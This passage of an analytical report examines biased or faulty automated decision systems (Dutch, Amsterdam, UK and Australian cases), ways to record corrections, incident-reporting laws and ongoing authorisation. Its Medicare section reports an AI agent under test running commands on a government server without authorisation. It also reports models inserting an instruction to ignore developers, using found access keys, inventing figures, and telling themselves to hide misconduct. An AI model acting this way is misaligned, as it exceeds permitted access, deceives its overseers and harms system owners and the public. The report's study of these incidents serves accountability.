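- The other 40% received more, which brought the average to about €40,400.
- The payments came to more than €1.7 billion in total.

Dividing the total by the average gives about 42,000 recognised parents, or roughly six in ten applicants. The scheme compensates parents for how the tax office treated them, whether or not the software selected them, so this figure doesn't estimate the model's errors. The payments don't measure each family's loss either. When the senate asked how often compensation exceeded the actual damage, the government replied with the figures above.

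Parents whose losses were greater can apply for additional compensation. Another 286 applications arrived between April 1 and June 1, after the March 31 deadline, according to a 2026 update in the Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. A letter in the same publications says the cabinet aims to have compensated all parents financially by the end of 2027, and acknowledges that no sum can fully make up for what happened to some of them. The whole recovery operation, which includes help for children, former partners and bereaved relatives, has a budget of €11.3 billion, according to government answers reproduced on berthub.eu.

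### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid a similar failure. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications and sent those above a cut-off to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more incorrect applications among those it did investigate, and avoid bias. None of the model's 15 features was a protected characteristic such as gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some might act as stand-ins for one.

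Amsterdam gave journalists the code and documentation for its welfare fraud algorithm and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* publishes the results. The journalists had to trust the city because they saw only totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

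For the first version of the model, the totals gave these rates:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and wrongly flagged more of them, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Both can be true because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants were labelled as worth investigating in the data. The rates in the table imply about 60%, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. Those labels came from caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were subjective, so the difference may partly reflect past bias.

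The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but equalising this measure doesn't treat honest applicants in each group equally. If the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.7% without any change in the labels, the system would still have flagged 34% of honest non-Dutch applicants, compared with 25.9% of honest Dutch ones. When a group has a smaller share of honest applicants, the system can flag a larger proportion of them before the city's measure shows a difference.

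Before relying on the model, the city tested it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators then rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The caseworkers it was meant to replace were also biased. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemingly Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

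The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This made the model less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with suspicion. In later tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the difference in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents.

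A more accurate model can reduce more than one gap at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far when it argues that this kind of trade-off is mathematically guaranteed. But reweighting alone gave this model no new information about anyone.

However, the city claimed in its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the early results had vindicated the team's approach.

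From June to August 2023, the model screened all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. In late November the city announced that it was shelving the project.

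The extra investigations probably happened because the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cut-off might have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and with only three months of applications, chance may have played some part. The pilot also had no comparison group, because the model had replaced the caseworkers entirely, so nobody could tell whether caseworkers would have done better with the same applications.

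### The UK model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests for the risk of fraud and sends the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the DWP scores around a million people a year.

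The department began using algorithms against this kind of fraud in 2021 but published little about how they affected different groups. According to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, the department mentioned a fairness analysis in one annual report and said the results raised no "immediate concerns", but did not include the results. In December 2024 the department refused to publish the equality assessment it had made before introducing the model. The minister, Western (2024), argued in *Department for Work and Pensions* that publishing it would make the model less effective against fraud.

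Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis from February 2024 that found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The legal charity Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom-of-information request. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the model's impact, and the department promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

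DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a full assessment published in July 2025, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It gives two ratios comparing each group with a comparison group, one for how often the model referred requests to staff as high risk and one for how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff declined to pay.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Share of referrals correct |
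| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age 16–24 | Age 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Age 45–54 | Age 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Age 55–65 | Age 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

(The model referred claimants aged 66 and over about 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

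The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and the referrals were about equally likely to be correct. The second finding sounds reassuring, but it means that non-UK nationals also had more than twice as many wrong referrals in proportion to their numbers. If q is the share of correct referrals among UK nationals, then

ratio of wrong referrals = 2.27 × (1 − 0.97q) / (1 − q)

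which is at least 2.27 whatever q is. By the same reasoning, people aged 55 to 65 had more than 2.8 times as many wrong referrals as those aged 35 to 44.

The department considers a result good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, because the model then refers more people from groups in which it finds more fraud. By that standard, the results for couples and people with an illness were good. But referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people, so a referral is much weaker evidence against a couple. The standard doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on whether each ratio is above or below 1.

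Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the analysis. The department didn't test for differences by ethnicity, sex or disability as the law defines it, because fewer than 70% of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. (Nationality isn't a separate protected characteristic under the Equality Act.) Amnesty International told Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", in a submission quoted by Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

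The department's main defence is that a person makes every decision. Staff receive a mix of high-risk and randomly chosen requests, and they don't see the score or whether the model made the referral. This is a sensible precaution, because staff can't easily defer to a score they don't see. When staff approved a referred request, the median extra wait was one day. That is a far smaller burden than a Dutch repayment demand, though the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

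Human review is less convincing as a measure of accuracy. The analysis counts every declined request as a correct referral, including any that staff declined wrongly. If staff were harder on one group, the model's referrals of that group would look more accurate. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, says that claimants can appeal payment decisions in the usual way, but the fairness analysis doesn't use the results of appeals.

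The department also claims that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection. Its random sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", but the meaning of that phrase is unclear. If half the sample came from each category, the ratio could hardly exceed 2, because the high-risk half alone would give the sample half the model's success rate. Presumably the department sampled the same fraction of each category or weighted the results, but it doesn't say which.

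Even if the claim is right, most referrals may still be wrong. The department estimates fraud and error in advances at between zero and £60 million of the £800 million paid, or at most 7.5%. If the share of fraudulent requests was similar, at most about 22% of referrals would be correct. The savings are also small. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), who then ran the department, puts them at less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 declined requests.

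The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. In December 2025 the department published the model's transparency record but withheld 17 fields, including the scale of use, the model's architecture and the training data. Without the number of referrals, outsiders can't use the published ratios to calculate how many people were wrongly referred.

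In August 2026, the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry without further action. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) explains that the department had shown the watchdog classified information and assured it that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. That rules out the most obvious problem in the Dutch childcare case, but it doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27. The Amsterdam model shows that other features can produce a gap between nationalities.

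Trendall reported that details of the retraining would appear in an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment in July 2026, and the committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) in September. The department is now testing another model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21% of such reviews find a payment error, so choosing claims poorly would put many people through unnecessary reviews.

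### Police searches of custody photographs

British police can use facial recognition software to compare a photograph of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software returns possible matches, and wrong ones can bring innocent people under suspicion. In late 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, admitted that the software was biased, after tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute.

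The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search returns a match when the person in the photograph isn't in the database. Lowering the threshold, the similarity score at which the software reports a match, finds more real suspects but also produces more false matches. At a lower setting, the rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

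These are differences in wrong matches, so different rates of offending can't explain them. The averages also depend on who took part in the test. If the 5.5% is an average over Black men and women, about 54% of the Black subjects must have been women. If 85% of the Black people in real police searches were men (an invented figure), the average would be 1.8%, which is still far above 0.04%. The rates for each sex are therefore more useful than a single figure for Black people.

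Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The complaint has some basis, since a stricter system can miss real offenders. But the number of potential suspects is a poor measure of success, because every false match adds to it.

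The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, although it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier.

The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. It planned to test the algorithm further in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review police use of facial recognition. The new algorithm may well be much better, but false matches are rare, so only a large test could rule out a big difference in their rates between groups.

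### Tests before use and records from use

Amsterdam's experience is the best evidence here that testing a system before use can't replace records of how it performs in use. The reweighted model did well on past applications but wrongly flagged different groups when it screened new ones. The earlier test was still worth doing because it revealed a strong bias while the flags had no consequences for anyone. Without it, the city might have launched the first version.

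Laboratory testers can identify every false match in a face search because they know who is in every photograph. False matches are harder to find in police records, because an investigator often can't tell whether the right person was in the database, and an innocent person may never learn that a search produced their name. But only records from actual use could show how many people officers questioned or arrested because of false matches.

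Evidence from before or after deployment can mislead if the evaluator chooses the wrong outcome. The US health score would have passed a test of its cost predictions both before hospitals adopted it and after years of use.

An operator could combine these approaches. It would first test the system on recent cases without acting on the results, as Amsterdam did. It would then let the system handle a random portion of new cases while staff handled the rest in the old way, and compare the mistakes each made. The operator would also check a random sample of cases the system didn't flag, as DWP does, and collect enough data on each group to compare error rates. Before starting, it would announce how large a gap in error rates would make it stop.

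Operators responded very differently to evidence of unequal treatment. Amsterdam stopped after a three-month pilot, the DWP kept its model running while it promised to retrain it, and police forces pressed to keep a system they knew was biased. In all three cases, the organisation that wanted to use the system also had a large say in whether its errors were acceptable.

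## Records of correction

Shelving a faulty model, as Amsterdam did, prevents new mistakes but doesn't repair the old ones. An operator that finds an error can reverse the individual decision, change the rule or model that produced it, or find and compensate everyone harmed by the same fault. Organisations often do the first without the others. Suppose an insurer's software misreads one billing code and refuses 400 patients wheelchairs. If 30 of them appeal and win, the insurer has corrected those 30 decisions, but the other 370 patients still don't have wheelchairs and the software will keep making the same mistake.

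A correction record lets outsiders see how far the operator went. For each fault it needs at least four dates: when the error happened, when the operator detected it, when the operator told the people affected, and when it repaired the damage. Outsiders can calculate the delays from these dates. Two further measures are

recurrence = errors of the same kind per 1,000 decisions after the fix

reach = affected people who received a remedy / all affected people

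Each measure has a weakness. "Repair" can mean a reversed decision, a new rule or a payment, so the record has to include the type of repair. The average time to detection covers only errors that somebody found, and it cannot be longer than the system has been running. Measuring reach requires a count of everyone affected, which an operator may not have if it deleted its logs.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a yearly total. When those records disagreed with the income the person had reported, and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the system divided the yearly total evenly across the fortnights.

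Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The system would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported no income. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 (an invented rule), the system would use correct figures to calculate a debt of A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600, even though she owes nothing.

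A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later found that the social services department had received internal legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way was inconsistent with the law. If that advice counts as detection, the time to detection was zero.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. He made similar rulings later that year. The government accepted the results for the individuals concerned but kept using the method on everyone else. It didn't appeal, so the question never reached a level of the tribunal that published its decisions, and the rulings set no public precedent. An evaluator would have counted each ruling as a successful correction, even though none of them changed the method.

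The Australian government stopped relying on income averaging alone to calculate welfare debts in November 2019, about 32 months after Carney's first ruling. Days later, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, it agreed to a Federal Court declaration that her debt was invalid. In May 2020 it promised refunds of A$721 million. Because it had a record of each debt and payment, it could refund people without waiting for them to apply, whereas the Dutch scheme for wronged parents depended on applications.

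Refunds didn't compensate anyone for having been pursued. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. The Royal Commission reported in 2023, and its evidence of what officials had known helped the claimants reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

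Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran the scheme, still has not fully carried out the Commission's recommendations on data matching, according to a national audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. It had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols, the documents that explain which records it compares and how.

### MiDAS in Michigan

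Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. For almost two years the system issued findings of fraud without human review. It looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and in some cases it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as Robodebt's. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

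The agency later re-examined 22,427 fully automated findings and reversed 20,965 of them:

20,965 / 22,427 ≈ 93.5%

This figure is stronger evidence than an overturn rate because the agency didn't limit the review to people who had appealed. It implies a positive predictive value of under 7%, not a false positive rate of 93.5%. Some people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

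The agency had stopped issuing fully automated findings by the autumn of 2015, and by 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. The state argued that it was immune from claims for damages, but Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that the claimants could sue. The state settled for $20 million that October, nine years after MiDAS began.

Robodebt and MiDAS used fixed rules rather than modern AI, which made some of the repair easier. Anyone can state the averaging rule in a sentence, a court can declare it unlawful, and a database search can list everyone the government applied it to. A learned model may wrongly reject thousands of people for reasons that no one can state in a sentence, so an operator can't use one successful appeal to identify the others who were wrongly rejected.

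Fixing a model is also harder than deleting a rule. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that an operator has to correct a deployed model quickly, which rules out retraining it from scratch. A faster patch may move the errors to other people, as the reweighting of Amsterdam's model seems to have done, so the operator has to retest the patched system. An operator that has kept the inputs and model version behind each past decision can also run the corrected system on old cases and contact everyone whose result changes.

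The institutional failures largely carry over. In both cases, the organisation treated a missing reply as proof of the claim and took money before anyone had checked it.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

A more recent case centres on a website, also run by Services Australia, that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, by asking it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have.

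The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

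| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent enters the portal | June 19, around 4–5 a.m. | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By August 12 | At most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | 83 |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The agency takes the portal offline | September 15 | 88 |
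| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | September 19 | 92 |
| The prime minister announces it | September 24 | 97 |

(The government dates the breach June 18, which was the date in California at the time. That gives the often-repeated delay of 84 days, but it mixes two time zones.)

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least another 29 to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have shared partial information sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed the breach might never have become known without the email.

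The government also had delays. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The agency then took four days to confirm the weakness and close the portal. It classed the incident as low impact.

Later findings changed the first account. In September the deputy prime minister said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In October OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. The emails released in November described the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare, one of the three sites. A good correction record keeps earlier statements alongside later ones, so that readers can see which claims an operator or government has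 revised.

The repair has been partial. The minister responsible asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected government site. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but has not published the full report, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations fit the findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that one recommendation was to consider a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

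A week before the public learned of the breach, OpenAI had introduced a timetable for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It promised to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly those that involve third parties, can take longer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. The Medicare breach would belong in that last group. The loosest deadline therefore applies to the cases where outsiders most need a warning, because they may have to fix a security flaw in their own systems.

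OpenAI published six other incidents at the same time. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives the dates for two of them. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to its own working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI detected this after 22 days and published it 38 days later. In the other, a model used access keys it had found in public code and then invented the figures it had been asked to find. OpenAI detected this after 10 days and published it 114 days later.

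The same disclosure includes a figure for recurrence, which is rarely reported. OpenAI detected models telling themselves to hide mistakes or other misconduct in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. This eightfold fall is encouraging if the monitoring was equally sensitive both times, but the rate would also fall if the later model were better at concealment.

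### Duties to report and repair

Existing laws set different deadlines, and most of them require a report rather than a repair.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report | Duty to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider learns of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Investigate and take corrective action |
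| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles (2025 version) | The company receives notice of a crash | 5 days for severe crashes; monthly for many minor ones | None in the order |
| US vehicle recall law | The manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | Tell owners, fix the vehicle free of charge and report how many are fixed |
| California's law on frontier developers (SB 53) | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None specified for affected people |
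| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer determines that a safety incident occurred | 72 hours | None specified for affected people |

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, so it will have little to apply to until the rules for those systems take effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed those rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

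In every row of the table, the clock starts only when the company knows something. Under a 15-day rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. None of the deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before the clock started. A company can also gain time by not looking for incidents, or by taking longer to decide that an event counts as one.

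The EU and California rules probably wouldn't have covered the breach. The agent was an internal test, not a high-risk system on the EU market, and California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a sign of catastrophic risk. Australia plans to have a regulator enforce rapid notification of incidents such as "misaligned behavior", according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). But the review only recommends that the government "consider" a mandatory deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and the review creates no duty yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

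Recall law is the most demanding because it requires manufacturers to report how many vehicles they have repaired. But a recall can reach every vehicle quickly without fixing the fault, so regulators also need to measure whether the fault recurs. In October 2025, US regulators opened an investigation after a video showed a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta passing a stopped school bus. Waymo changed its software by November 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It runs the fleet and can update it remotely, so it could change every car's software before filing. However, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more illegal passes after Waymo said it had updated the software.

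### When more recorded errors are good news

The number of errors in a record depends on how many occurred and how many somebody noticed:

recorded errors = actual errors × share detected

Suppose an operator makes 200 errors in one year and detects 10% of them. The next year it makes 120 and detects 40%. Its recorded errors rise from 20 to 48, even though it made fewer errors. Ranking operators by the number of errors they record would penalise this one for detecting a larger share of its errors.

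OpenAI's incident count grew, and by October it had warned more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, after searching about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of over $500,000 a day. Anthropic, a competitor, told the same inquiry that it had found no such incidents involving Australian government websites. We can't tell which company's agents behaved better without knowing how thoroughly each company searched. OpenAI warned that its reports do not indicate how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

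But an operator shouldn't be able to excuse every increase as better detection. Services Australia recorded 3,646 privacy incidents in 2020–21 and 11,413 in 2024–25, and IDM reports that malicious actors caused much of that rise. An evaluator can distinguish better detection from a real increase by checking a random sample of the same size each year with the same method, or by planting known errors and counting how many the operator's monitoring catches. If the detection rate stays at 40% while the number of recorded errors doubles, the system is getting worse.

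Penalties also affect the count, because a company that is penalized for every error it reports has a reason to stop looking for errors. Australia expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report in time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This makes sense if the protection applies to the reporting rather than the harm. Otherwise, a company could avoid its duty to compensate people by reporting promptly.

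### Estimating the errors nobody found

When two groups search for errors separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of the total. Suppose that an operator's staff find 40 errors, outsiders find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The staff found 12 of the outsiders' 30 errors, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all errors, then their 40 errors imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

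The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance alone would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64 to 129 for the total number of errors.

The larger problem is the assumption that an error on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the other list. Both groups find obvious errors more easily. Imagine that the true total is 250, of which 50 are obvious and 200 are subtle:

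| | Obvious errors (50) | Subtle errors (200) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by staff | 60%, or 30 | 5%, or 10 | 40 |
| Found by outsiders | 40%, or 20 | 5%, or 10 | 30 |
| Expected on both lists | 12 | 0.5 | about 12 |

The lists look the same as before, and the formula still gives about 100, although the real number is 250. The overlap is high because both groups caught the same easy cases, and it gives almost no information about the subtle ones. Agarwal and colleagues reject the method for content moderation because an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to be appealed and to fail an audit. They consider the estimate too unstable to be useful.

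That seems right for a single headline figure. But the estimate can still be useful as a rough minimum when an evaluator has good reason to think that the two groups tend to find the same errors. If they search in different places, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. This can easily happen, because staff can inspect a model's training and logs, while users see only what it does to them. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that no single kind of auditor can see everything.

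The lists also have to be compiled independently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run outside the companies, has an entry for the Medicare breach, but the entry relies on what Australian officials announced after OpenAI's email. No outsider is known to have found the breach before that email, so counting the entry as an independent discovery would inflate the overlap. If the overlap were zero, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

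### Being correctable or being right first time

Some philosophers think that the ability to correct mistakes matters more than getting decisions right at the start. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political theory should stop asking who should rule and ask instead how institutions can keep bad rulers from doing too much damage and let citizens remove them without violence. He also favoured small reforms over grand plans, because people can see what a small reform did and undo it. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that people are unfree when someone can interfere in their lives arbitrarily, even if that person treats them well, and that citizens therefore need an effective way to contest the state's decisions about them.

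Popper's argument supports changing a bad rule, while Pettit's supports the affected person's right to challenge a decision even when it was correct. A Robodebt recipient who really owed money was still entitled to see the calculation and challenge it.

In *Lessons from the Invention of Law*, an online essay written with the AI model Claude, Hanazawa applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that people who disagree about what is right can all support correctability, because anyone who loses it also loses the means to defend their other values. This argument is less persuasive to whoever is currently in charge, who may prefer to make their own values permanent. He makes a stronger case for his practical worry that AI, which can now filter complaints, assist reviewers and draft new rules, may become part of the process that is supposed to correct it.

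Being able to correct a system quickly can matter more than its initial accuracy. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 decisions a day. One gets 1% wrong, but its operator finds and removes the fault after ten days, by which time it has made 100 errors. The other gets only 0.2% wrong, but its fault lasts for two years and causes about 1,460 errors.

10 errors a day × 10 days = 100 people harmed

2 errors a day × 730 days = 1,460 people harmed

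The case for correctability doesn't fail just because some harms cannot be undone, since 100 irreversible harms are still better than 1,460. The Robodebt Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts, a harm no refund could repair. Stopping Robodebt after Carney's first ruling would have spared many people from ever receiving a notice.

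The argument fails when most of the damage comes before anyone can react. If the first error could shut down a hospital's power supply or release a dangerous pathogen, a ten-day repair time doesn't help, and the operator has to show beforehand that the error is very unlikely. Being able to suspend the system doesn't help either if nobody can do it in time.

In benefits, insurance and similar decisions, operators can often make the harm reversible by acting more slowly. Michigan could have waited for a claimant's reply, and for a person to read it, before taking any wages. The delay would have cost the state some money where the fraud was real, but the state upheld fewer than 7% of the automated findings it reviewed.

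## Ongoing authorisation

Robodebt and MiDAS both kept running until somebody managed to stop them. Ongoing authorisation reverses the default, so that a system has to stop unless someone with the power to refuse agrees, on fresh evidence, that it may continue. An arrangement of this kind has five elements:

- A stated scope: which decisions the system may make, about whom and under what conditions.
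- An authority that is independent of the operator.
- Required evidence, which the authority specifies before anyone knows the results.
- An expiry date, or a list of events that trigger a review.
- A power to withdraw permission.

One-off approval lacks the fourth element, because the inspector who tests and approves the system never has to look at it again. Monitoring often lacks the fifth element. For example, Meta reports how often it restores posts that its software removed, but it doesn't need anyone's renewed permission to keep using the software.

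### Origins in federal computer security

US federal agencies have long needed a formal authorisation to operate their computer systems. In 2011, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), pointed out that a single approval is weak because it rests on evidence from one moment, while systems and threats keep changing. Agencies had been renewing authorisations every three years, and continuous monitoring became an accepted way to meet the renewal requirement, according to a copy of the rule published by the security company Tenable.

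The current version of NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, from December 2018, requires a senior "authorizing official" to accept the risk of running a system. The official can't delegate that decision. The official also sets conditions, decides how often to review them, and lists events that require an earlier review, such as a security breach or a major change to the system. A new official has to accept the risk afresh or change the terms.

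The official can also withdraw permission, and an operator's failure to keep up its monitoring may be reason enough. That rule addresses a problem in most incident-reporting laws, which let a company delay its duties by not looking for incidents.

The framework fits decisions about the public less well. The authorising official works for the agency and typically controls the system's budget or runs the programme that depends on it. NIST expects independent assessors to check the more sensitive systems, but the official decides how independent they must be. The evidence concerns security and privacy, so a benefits system could have excellent passwords, backups and access controls and still wrongly accuse thousands of people of fraud.

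Under NIST's version of ongoing authorisation, the official can replace the fixed termination date with regular reviews once an agency's monitoring is good enough. This saves a lot of repeated paperwork, but a system can keep running after a missed review, whereas with a fixed date it would lose its permission if nobody renewed its authorisation in time.

### Five regimes compared

| Regime | Scope | Who decides | Evidence | Expiry or trigger | Withdrawal |
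| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal computer security | One system, under set conditions | An official in the same agency | Monitoring of security and privacy controls | Review dates, incidents, major changes | The official rescinds permission |
| FDA change plans | A device's approved use and planned changes | The FDA | Tests against preset criteria | A change outside the plan | Recall or withdrawal |
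| California driverless permits | Approved places and driving conditions | Two state agencies | Test records, crash reports, safety information | Expansion, or a risk to the public | Suspension or revocation |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | One high-impact use of AI | The agency that uses it | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring | Regular review and significant changes | The agency stops using it |
| EU AI Act | An intended purpose | Usually the provider at first, then public authorities | Technical file and monitoring data | Substantial modification; some certificates expire | Authorities order the system off the market |

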